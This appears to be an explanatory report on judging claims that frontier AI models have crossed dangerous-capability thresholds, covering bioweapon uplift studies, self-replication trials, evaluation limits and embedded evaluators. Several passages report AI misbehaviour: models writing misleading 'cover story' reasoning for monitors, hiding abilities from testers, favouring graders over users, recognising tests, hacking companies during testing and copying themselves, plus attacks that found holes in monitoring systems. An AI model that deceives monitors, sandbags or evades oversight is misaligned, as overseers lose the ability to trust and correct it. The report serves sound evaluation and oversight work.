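Anthropic now calls its lower threshold CB-1 and its upper threshold CB-2. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers replacing the specialists needed to make new ones. Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 in June and Claude Opus 5 in July as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, gives that same rating to both, which are one model with different safeguards.

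In its own September overview of GPT-6 Astra's safety, OpenAI announced a Critical rating for cybersecurity but did not mention a biological one.

Anthropic found the CB-2 threshold harder to judge. In June, it concluded that Mythos 5 was below the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it decided that Mythos 5.1 was also below the threshold, because the model had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

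Much of the evidence came from small groups of specialists, who worked with the model on attack scenarios and rated its help from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists rated the model about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0. With only three chemists, the spread may reflect how each one used the model as much as what it could do. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4.

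Another exercise came closer to the wording of CB-2. Five teams, each pairing a PhD biologist with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. The biologist was a plant disease specialist in two teams and a general microbiologist in the other three. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Of the nine participants who gave an opinion, seven thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

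This is a warning sign, because CB-2 is about whether a model can stand in for scarce specialists. But every team used the model, so the exercise could not measure how much the model added. The specialists also noticed technical problems that the model missed, and nobody had to make the plan work in a laboratory. Anthropic's conclusion is plausible, but a few more experts with different opinions might have changed it.

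### The argument that public models had already crossed the line

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey think the companies noticed the danger too late. In June 2025, a month after Anthropic's decision on Opus 4, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argued that ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, all from 2024, could already guide people through work of this kind. The research organisation RAND published the final version that December.

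In that version, Brent and McKelvey conclude that models can already guide "motivated users to develop biological weapons". This closely resembles what the companies' lower thresholds describe. If they are right, models had crossed those thresholds well before the precautionary ratings of 2025, and one of the three models cannot be recalled, because anyone could download Llama's weights.

Brent and McKelvey reject a common assumption in safety assessments, that biological weapons require so much tacit knowledge that written advice cannot take a novice very far. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people pick up through practice and find hard to put into words, such as a cook's ability to tell by touch when dough is ready. Brent and McKelvey break this know-how down into separate abilities, such as obtaining materials or solving a problem that comes up midway, and argue that a model can explain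 these in words.

Brent and McKelvey's main historical case is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no real scientific training and learned from material he found online. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on the final version, says they consider his chemistry harder than laboratory work with animal viruses.

Breivik's case shows that a determined amateur can sometimes learn difficult technical work alone. It is little help in estimating how often this happens, because people who tried and gave up rarely leave a record. Success with explosives also may not carry over to biology, where the material is alive and can fail for reasons a beginner cannot see. The companies' thresholds concern what a model adds, and Breivik managed without AI. If the internet was enough for him, his success is poor evidence that a model would have added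 much.

Brent and McKelvey's more direct evidence is a set of conversations with the three models about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. They report that the models gave accurate instructions and guidance, and that users could get such help by giving a plausible, legitimate reason for asking.

This does show that the models could provide more information than their makers' reassurances suggested. But a researcher who already understands the task knows what to ask and can recognise a good answer, while a novice may ask the wrong question or follow a wrong answer for weeks. A model must give correct instructions to reach the companies' lower thresholds, but that is not enough, because those thresholds describe what a person can accomplish with the model.

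They also argue that existing benchmarks overlook the ways AI can help both novices and skilled people. Few researchers would now defend them as a good measure of real danger, but it is disputed whether the benchmarks make models look too safe or too dangerous.

Brent and McKelvey's work is most persuasive as a criticism of the companies, which had treated tacit knowledge as a barrier without testing how strong it was. It doesn't prove that the 2024 models had crossed a threshold, because that could only be tested with novices in a laboratory.

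### What a high score in virology means

The best-known written test in this area is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety and published in 2025. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which are mostly about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Many questions include an image, and a question can have several correct options. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

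Expert virologists average 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. OpenAI's o3 had already outscored 94% of the experts in spring 2025.

These scores are good evidence that a model knows the kind of thing a virologist would otherwise have to explain. They are much less useful for deciding when a model crossed a threshold, because models passed the human average long ago. Even GPT-4o, which OpenAI had never rated High, beat the human average in OpenAI's version of the virology test, so a company that used that average as its threshold would have had to declare it crossed in 2024.

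Small score differences between models mean even less. When Anthropic updated its version of the test in 2026, Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. Anthropic did not consider these changes meaningful.

The company has similar doubts about a test in which models design DNA fragments. It plans to drop the test because the automatic grading may reject designs that would work and accept some that would not.

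### The trial that put novices in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran the largest public trial of whether AI models help beginners with hands-on biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in February. Earlier hands-on trials were short or had ten or fewer participants.

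The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, most of them undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to both AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have internet access with AI tools blocked. Both groups had eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, to work on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants worked with a harmless virus in a fully equipped laboratory, but they had no instructions and had to work out which materials to use.

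The assessors did not know which group each sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the study and had a representative on the advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Almost nobody did.

| Share completing the three core tasks | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
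| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The models clearly helped far less than either group had expected. But with nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial like theirs would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

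Other results suggest that the models did help somewhat. In growing cells, the easiest laboratory task after basic pipetting, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the successful members of the AI group tended to finish several days sooner. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher success rate on 21 of them. Pooling the results, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62.

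The trial is the closest thing to a check on the precautionary ratings of 2025. Participants could use Claude Opus 4 from the start and GPT-5 from August, both without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. In this laboratory, the two models, which their makers were treating as dangerous, gave beginners modest help at most. However, the result does not rule out a meaningful effect, and it cannot show that the companies were wrong to take precautions.

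Success was also easier in some ways than in a real attempt, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and let people do the tasks separately. But other conditions made it harder. Participants could not study at home, had only four hours of training in using AI, and had much less reason to persist than someone planning an attack. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures to estimate the worst case.

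The models have since improved a great deal, but nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with the models of late 2026. The best evidence on the lower threshold is therefore about systems more than a year old. Newer studies have tested computer-based work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used written tests for ten novices without a scientific background and coding tasks for 47 others who knew some programming. Such a study can measure how well people find and use information with a model's help, but not whether they could keep a cell culture alive.

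### Why strong answers and weak laboratory results can both be true

In a written test, an expert has already worked out a clear question for the model. A beginner in the laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, decide which details matter, describe them to the model, judge its answer and carry it out by hand. A mistake at any of these steps can prevent the model's knowledge from helping.

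Hong and colleagues found that participants could get good instructions for growing cells, but when they had to assemble DNA, the models often suggested the wrong sequences or materials. The AI group first requested materials sooner but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. Two in five never uploaded an image, although much of the work depends on what things look like. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show movements that are hard to describe.

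Anthropic's testers noticed something similar in Mythos 5.1. Users who knew enough to challenge the model caught its errors, while others carried them into their plans. The model also tended to reassure people about practical obstacles until they pressed it.

The gap widens over several steps. In a hypothetical four-step project, a beginner has a 50% chance of getting each of the two steps that require knowledge right, and a 20% chance on each of the two that require skilled hands. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 1%.

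Now suppose a model answers every question perfectly and the beginner always understands the answers. The first two chances rise to 100%, and the chance of finishing quadruples to 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The model would get a perfect score on any written test, yet 96% of beginners would still fail. In a trial with 75 people in each group, researchers would expect about one success without the model and three with it, far too few to tell the model's help from luck.

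This also shows why a weak laboratory result may not stay reassuring. If better video guidance or a robot raised the success rate of each manual step from 20% to 60%, the chance of finishing with the model's help would rise from 4% to 36%.

### Meaningful help compared with what?

OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's CB-1 both depend on how much a model adds to what people could do without it, so a success rate is meaningful only with a comparison. The invented figures below assume that, with a new model, 10% of novices and 52% of trained graduate students would finish some dangerous task.

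| People and what they would otherwise have | Success without the new model | Success with it | Ratio | Extra successes per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices with textbooks | 1% | 10% | 10 | 9 |
| Novices with the internet of 2021 | 4% | 10% | 2.5 | 6 |
| Novices with an older AI model that anyone can download | 8% | 10% | 1.25 | 2 |
| Graduate students with the internet of 2021 | 40% | 52% | 1.3 | 12 |

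The first three rows describe the same model and the same people, yet a critic could truthfully report that the model makes success ten times as likely, and the company could truthfully report an increase of a quarter.

OpenAI's framework uses the comparison in the second row, with the tools available in 2021 as the baseline. In 2025, Anthropic likewise aimed its protections at help beyond what was possible without large language models. Active Site's trial made nearly the same comparison, because it blocked AI tools in one group. If the invented figures for that row were true, the expected result would have been about three successes in one group and seven or eight in the other, and the trial could easily have failed to detect the difference.

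The third row matters for a different decision, whether to release the new model. If a freely available model already takes novices to 8%, withholding the new one prevents only two successes per hundred attempts. A company may find this a convenient reason to release it. But if its competitors reasoned the same way about their next models, the success rate could climb from 4% to 50% without any single release looking important. OpenAI's fixed date avoids this problem.

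A threshold about novices can miss how much a model helps people with more training. In the last row, the ratio for graduate students is small, but the model adds twice as many successes per hundred people as it does among novices with the same tools. OpenAI's experts expected ChatGPT agent to help graduate students most, and Brent and McKelvey criticise benchmarks for overlooking help to people who are already skilled.

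### Does precaution make "crossed" less informative?

Anthropic's September system card describes crossing the lower threshold in three ways. In the summary, the company judges that Mythos 5.1 "has CB-1 capabilities". Later it says it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold, and that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as if they did. After reporting its test results, it concludes that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold. Someone who read only the summary would think Anthropic had found that the model crossed the threshold, but the rest of the document describes a precaution.

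Whether a model has reached a threshold or is only being treated as having reached it can determine whether a company kept its word. In the comments on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post about the release of Claude Opus 4, one reader was unsure how the two differed and asked whether the difference meant that Anthropic had not technically broken an earlier commitment. A promise that takes effect when a model "reaches" a level is easier to avoid if the company only ever treats its models as having reached it.

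There is still a good case for precaution. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological risks, praised OpenAI in its *Risky Business* for rating ChatGPT agent High without definitive evidence. Waiting for proof would have meant waiting for experiments that nobody could ethically run. If the precaution was unnecessary, OpenAI would have spent money on safeguards and sometimes blocked legitimate biologists. Those are real harms, but small compared with an epidemic.

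The public loses a way to tell one model from another. Opus 4 in 2025 and Mythos 5.1 sixteen months later both count as models that might help novices with known weapons, although the newer one is far more capable. Anthropic also has little reason to settle whether a model has crossed the threshold. It says that once it has the necessary protections in place, it may spend less time discussing the question. That is a sensible use of its staff's time, but it means that a provisional rating can last indefinitely. Anthropic does not appear to have confirmed or ruled out that Opus 4 crossed the threshold.

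Anthropic says that Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 have not crossed the upper threshold, CB-2, but it restricts access to their abilities in research biology anyway. If it had handled CB-2 as it handled the lower threshold in 2025, its doubts in June might have been enough for a precautionary designation.

A formal CB-2 designation would probably change these models' safeguards only a little, because Anthropic mainly plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use at that level, and it has already begun to do so. The public would still learn more from it than from another CB-1 rating, because Anthropic would be acknowledging that it could no longer rule out its model being able to replace one of the few people who know how to make a new biological weapon.

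## How outsiders can judge a claim without seeing the internal tests

Most outsiders will never see the logs, test results or staff discussions behind a claim that a model has crossed a danger threshold. But companies publish their thresholds and some of their evidence, so a careful reader can often work out which parts of a claim are well supported and which rest on an assumption.

### A procedure for checking a claim

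1. Find the version of the safety framework in force when the events happened. Until February 24, 2026, a Claude model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher would have crossed one of Anthropic's thresholds. After that date, the same model would not necessarily have crossed any.
2. Copy out the threshold and split it into conditions, noting whether a model must meet all of them or only one. OpenAI's Critical level for hacking offers two alternatives, each with several requirements.
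3. List the evidence for and against each condition, and who observed it. If nobody has published anything about a condition, leave it blank.
4. Ask what else could explain each piece of evidence. A model might have succeeded because the answers were in its training data, because somebody left a password exposed, or because a person helped. It might have failed because its testers gave it poor tools or too little time.
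5. Judge separately whether the model has the capability and whether the company broke a promise. The second question is mostly about dates: what the company knew, what it had undertaken to do by then, and what it did.
6. Where the wording is ambiguous, state a confidence for each reading. "Probably yes if one well-defended network is enough, probably not if it takes several" is more useful than a single verdict.

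People easily mistake an impressive feat for proof that a model has crossed a danger threshold. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, suggests asking who would use the capability, which obstacle the model removes for them, and which obstacles remain. Its *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes an August 2026 experiment in which researchers used AI to generate thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 and got 16 working viruses.

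The experiment took expert researchers, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory screening. Because of this, a headline could truthfully say that AI had designed working viruses, yet the experiment would still be poor evidence that a chatbot could help a novice make a known weapon, which is what OpenAI's High level describes. It is more relevant to the upper thresholds, which concern experts making new agents, though a virus that kills bacteria is very different from a weapon against people.

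Explaining why an incident happened is usually the hardest part of using it as evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes between causes in the system itself, such as its training data; causes in its surroundings, such as malicious instructions planted in something it reads; and errors, such as misunderstanding a request. Investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system, and details of the tools the agent used to tell these apart. Public databases of AI incidents usually lack an agent's written reasoning, because developers contribute voluntarily and the reasoning may be sensitive. Outsiders can therefore often establish what an agent did, but not why. This matters less when judging a claim about capability, provided they can find out how much help the agent had.

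### The self-replication claim of December 2024

Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai stated their conclusion in the title of a December 2024 paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They connected two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, to software tools and told them to replicate themselves. The Llama system produced a separate, working copy of itself in 50% of trials, and the Qwen system did so in 90%.

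Both models were weaker than OpenAI's and Google's flagship models. Pan and colleagues noted that the two companies had reported the lowest level of risk in this area for those flagship models. It looked as if the companies had missed something.

However, Pan and colleagues were not applying any company's threshold. Their red line was closer to a statement that Chinese and Western scientists had issued in Beijing that March, which called for no AI system to be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". OpenAI's threshold at the time was much higher. A model could reach the top level for autonomy in OpenAI's framework by surviving and copying itself in the outside world, with little human direction and without anyone detecting or stopping it.

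| What a strict reading would require | What the Fudan trials showed |
|---|---|
| The system makes a working copy of itself | Yes, in half or more of the trials |
| It does so without human help | Partly. Nobody guided the copying, but the researchers gave the order and built the tools |
| It gets its own weights out of a protected system | Not tested. The weights were already within its reach |
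| It obtains its own computing power | Not tested |
| It survives while people try to find and stop it | Not tested under realistic conditions |

The claim was correct on a loose reading, because the systems could copy themselves without a person carrying out the steps. But copying files and starting a program are ordinary computing tasks. The trials provided almost no evidence about what would make a self-copying model hard to stop, so they did not contradict OpenAI's decision to rate its o1 model Low for autonomy. Meta and Alibaba did not break a promise either, since neither had published a safety framework yet.

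In March 2025, the Fudan researchers reported that 11 of 32 systems could replicate themselves, including one small enough to run on a personal computer. The following month, AISI published *RepliBench*, which tests separately whether a model can obtain resources, get hold of model weights, install itself elsewhere and keep running. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. On the hardest versions, that fell to 9. AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly. In December 2025, it reported that success rates on simplified replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

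The Fudan claim was therefore premature on the strict reading, though it was right about the trend. A company's Low rating from the same month would also have been a bad guide to the following year. All these results are about a year old or more, so they cannot rule out that the claim is true on the strict reading for the models of late 2026, some of which can break into a hardened network unaided.

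### Why a success proves more than a failure

One genuine success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not bring it out.

A model can fail every attempt in a small test by chance, even if it has the ability being tested. If it fails all ten attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After a hundred straight failures, the limit is about 3%. A tester who makes only ten attempts will usually miss an ability that works 1% of the time, but an attacker running a thousand copies of the model could expect about ten successes.

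Elicitation can also fail for reasons that more attempts would not fix. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide known abilities, then tested which methods could recover them. Careful prompting worked on multiple-choice questions. On programming tasks, only further training restored the ability in the models they had made most resistant. An outside tester who can prompt a model but cannot retrain it might have concluded that these models lacked the ability.

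A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could tell tests from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline and 50% for guessing. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily cheat on it, but Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI showing that awareness of evaluation affects how models behave. In other joint work, Apollo and OpenAI found that as reinforcement learning went on, models could increasingly favour satisfying a grader over doing what a user had asked.

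Working conditions also limit what testers can do. Testers told Axios in July 2026 that companies sometimes gave them days with a model before release, instead of the weeks they once had. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, several testers often have to share one connection to the model, and they reach its usage cap before they can finish a large test. Realistic tests are also expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said that a hard test of finding unpublished software flaws, or zero-days, would require buying information about them at $50,000 to $100,000 each and bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

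Findings that a model can't do something also go out of date. AISI reported in May 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete by themselves was doubling every few months, as CSIS notes. A finding from January may be wrong by summer, even for the same model, if somebody has built better tools for it.

Some failures are still informative. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through AISI's hardest simulated network, while two later OpenAI models always did when their runs finished. Their success showed that the task was possible and the testers' tools were adequate, so Sol's failure is harder to blame on either. A failure is also stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when the testers were able to retrain the model, gave it many attempts, and looked for signs that it was holding back.

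Successes also need checking, because a model may have memorised the answer or found a way to score well without doing the task. Even a real success may meet only some of a threshold's conditions.

### How much weight each kind of evidence deserves

The table ranks the main kinds of evidence for a claim that a model has a dangerous capability, from strongest to weakest. The order is a rule of thumb, since a detailed system card can easily be stronger evidence than a badly documented incident.

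| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A company's admission | What the people with the best access believe about the model | "Cannot rule out" is weaker than "has", and the company picks the timing |
| A real incident with published records | What the model did against a target nobody had prepared for it | Depends on the victim's defences and covers only some conditions |
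| An external evaluator's findings | Performance or internal evidence, judged by someone other than the maker | Limits on time and scope, and redactions |
| Tests of a released model | Results that other people can repeat | Safeguards may hide the ability, and stronger models may exist inside the company |
| A system card | Which tests the company ran and how it interpreted them | The company chose the tests and what to leave out |
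| A legal filing | What a company will state at the risk of liability, or what its opponent hopes to prove | Lawyers wrote it to win or to protect a client |
| Employees' accounts | What insiders fear and argue about | Often anonymous and seldom about a specific threshold |

A company's admission that its model passed a danger threshold deserves the most weight, because admitting this usually hurts the company. A denial does the company no harm, so it deserves much less weight unless the company publishes the tests behind it.

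System cards and legal filings are more useful for judging a claim that a company broke a promise than for judging other claims, because they record what the company promised and what it says it did. For example, OpenAI acknowledged in a system card that its monitoring would not have met the stricter reading of its own rule. A company's own filing, such as Anthropic's to securities regulators, deserves more weight than an opponent's unproven complaint, such as California's against OpenAI.

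Companies often run models internally without the safeguards they put on products, and system cards may not reflect this. At a briefing in September 2026, Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI said that the evaluations companies publish before a release "maybe have not been representative" of how they have actually used the model. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic, which said in July that Claude models that hacked three companies during testing had been running without the monitoring and classifiers used on public versions. A card can accurately describe a model's hacking ability and still mislead readers about where the model has run without safeguards.

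Outsiders have the most freedom to test models that anyone can download. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluations since 2023, twelve of them in partnership with developers. The other three, done without company involvement, were all of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. Outsiders can test a released American model through its public interface, but they generally need its maker's cooperation to test it before release or with safeguards reduced.

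Employees' accounts became important in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely. According to the sources, some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading "cover story" reasoning for the people monitoring them.

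Mills is unlikely to have found only a few unhappy people, given the number of sources and that they described two rival companies. The companies' replies did not dispute the general account. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back.

The article is weak evidence, though, that a particular model has crossed a threshold. The sources did not tie their fears to a specific rating or to the wording of a framework, and a model may be hard to control because of its behavior as well as its capabilities. Readers also cannot tell how many of the sources had seen test results and how many had heard about them from colleagues. The article is more useful as a reason to ask both companies how they have rated their unreleased models. An employee who named a model,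 a test and a score, even anonymously, would give much stronger evidence, because the company would have something definite to confirm or deny.

### A worked example with invented numbers

A person's confidence in a claim is easier to defend if they can show how they calculated it. Under Bayes' rule, they multiply the odds they gave the claim before the new evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

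Suppose an invented company, Northfield, has a threshold for models that can break into "well-defended systems" without human help. One of its models escapes from a test and breaks into a delivery company's network. On a loose reading, a model meets the threshold if it can break into the systems of an ordinary company with up-to-date software and a security team. A strict reading requires that it be able to break into several systems as well protected as a bank's.

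Before the incident, an outsider estimates from the results of Northfield's previous model that the new one has a 20% chance of meeting the loose reading (odds of 1 to 4) and a 5% chance of meeting the strict one (odds of 1 to 19). The outsider also estimates that a model meeting the loose reading would have a 6% chance of causing an incident like this during testing, whether or not it also met the strict one. A weaker model would have a 0.5% chance, because it would need a lucky mistake by the victim.

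For the loose reading, the likelihood ratio is 12 (6 ÷ 0.5). This raises the odds from 1:4 to 12:4, a probability of 75%.

The incident is weaker evidence that the model meets the strict reading, because a model that falls short of it could still have broken into a delivery company. The outsider had put the chance that the model fell short of the strict reading at 95%, with 15 points for a model that met only the loose reading and 80 for a weaker one. The weighted average chance of an incident across those two cases is about 1.4% ((15 × 6% + 80 × 0.5%) ÷ 95). The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 4.4, which raises the probability that the model meets the strict reading from 5% to 19%.

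Now suppose the outsider learns that the delivery company had left a password with broad access exposed online. A weaker model could have exploited that too, so the outsider raises the estimated chance that a weaker model would cause the incident from 0.5% to 3%.

| Reading of the threshold | Before the incident | After the incident | After learning of the password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 20% | 75% | 33% |
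| Strict | 5% | 19% | 8% |

Two people could agree on every fact and every estimate in the middle column and still disagree about whether the model had probably crossed the line, because they define "well-defended" differently. The password matters almost as much as the wording, so it helps to look for other explanations before settling on a number.

To estimate the chance of a broken promise, the outsider also has to estimate how likely it is that Northfield failed to do what it had promised for a model over the threshold. If the outsider puts that at 40%, then before the password came to light, the chance of a broken promise was 30% on the loose reading (0.75 × 0.4) and about 8% on the strict one.

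The most common mistake in this kind of calculation is to count the same evidence twice. If Northfield publishes a log of the break-in and five newspapers write about it, the log and the articles together count as one piece of evidence. A new likelihood ratio requires evidence from a separate source, such as a fresh test against other targets.

### What evaluators inside the companies can see

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026), Apollo Research argues that outside testing of finished models comes too late. It says the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, and that many risks depend on a company's procedures and monitoring as much as on the model. It proposes putting outside evaluators inside the companies, with the access an employee would have.

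Anthropic and OpenAI both promised something like this in September. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made his pledge on September 12 in response to Anthropic's. The two companies then made quite different arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 15, 2026 | November 16, 2026 |
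| People and time | Six METR staff | Six people from Apollo Research for four months; a team from Transluce for six weeks |
| Access | "Employee-like", with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | A separate agreed scope for each assessor, with no access to internal Slack |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic says embedded evaluators can speak directly to employees | Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with an employee who is not on a pre-approved list |
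| Publication | No veto for Anthropic, which can require some redactions | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and report their conclusions. Anthropic's lack of a veto is the most valuable term for the public, and Boero (2026) put it in the headline of a French news report, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. Outsiders may get only a conclusion without its evidence, as largely happened with METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

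OpenAI's terms drew more criticism. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed "to really be allowed to talk to employees". Von Arx said that evaluators discover what they have overlooked by talking to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to other employees. It is right about the standards, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) makes the same point. But Altman had promised "employee-like access", and few employees need approval to talk to a colleague. Mowshowitz seems right that the assessors are credible and the work is worth having, but that it falls short of the pledge.

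OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This term is especially useful to outsiders because, if Apollo reports that it found no sign of a problem, they can check whether it was allowed to look in the relevant place.

Neither arrangement is designed to decide whether a model belongs at High or Critical. Apollo will investigate whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviours such as deception and manipulation. Because this work examines what models tend to do and how well the company would notice, it will help outsiders judge OpenAI's safeguards much more than its capability ratings.

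After the Hugging Face attack, METR set out what a full investigation of such an incident would need. Investigators should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar episodes. For an even more thorough investigation, the company would retrain models without parts of the data to find the cause. The work could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*, though METR suggested that investigators could publish the basic facts sooner through a narrower first inquiry.

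METR and Redwood's inquiry that August fell well short of this, mainly because the investigators could not run the research model. Even a full inquiry would mostly explain why the agents misbehaved, and would not settle whether the model was Critical.

### Who benefits from which answer

Campaign groups such as Encode AI and the Midas Project want stricter rules for AI companies. Their case is stronger if a model has passed a danger threshold, so when a threshold is ambiguous, they have a reason to prefer a reading under which the model has passed it. But they argue mostly from public documents, so a reader can check their work in an afternoon. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project's reading was the better one.

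A company can benefit from either a low or a high danger rating. A lower rating means fewer duties and an earlier release. A higher one can make a product look powerful to customers and investors, and can support a call for rules that would also bind competitors. Outsiders therefore have reason to be a little suspicious of both dramatic announcements and reassurances, and to look for the tests behind them.

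Evaluators depend on the companies for access. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that because companies let testers in voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". METR also depends on donors. Its *Updates* lists commitments of around $71 million raised in the six months to August 2026, for work that includes tracking AI self-improvement and investigating incidents. Donors who fund such work presumably think the danger is real. So METR has some reason to be gentle with companies and some reason to find risks worth studying, and it is hard to say which is stronger.

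Other evaluators have closer commercial ties to the companies they assess. Anthropic said in October that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. A month earlier, it had announced that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for evaluation. Accenture, which helps businesses adopt AI, will be one of the evaluators. It may do excellent work, but it has more to lose from a damning report about Anthropic than a nonprofit does. Apollo was already preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it argued that embedded evaluators were necessary. Its argument still looks sound, because most of the agents in the July attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so pre-release tests would not have covered it.

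Outsiders can judge an evaluator better by its past reports than by its funding. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, a less dramatic conclusion than an organisation that studies catastrophic risk could have reached. It has also published findings that were probably unwelcome to companies. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR and Redwood reported that a three-week attack on OpenAI's monitoring had also found several new vulnerabilities.
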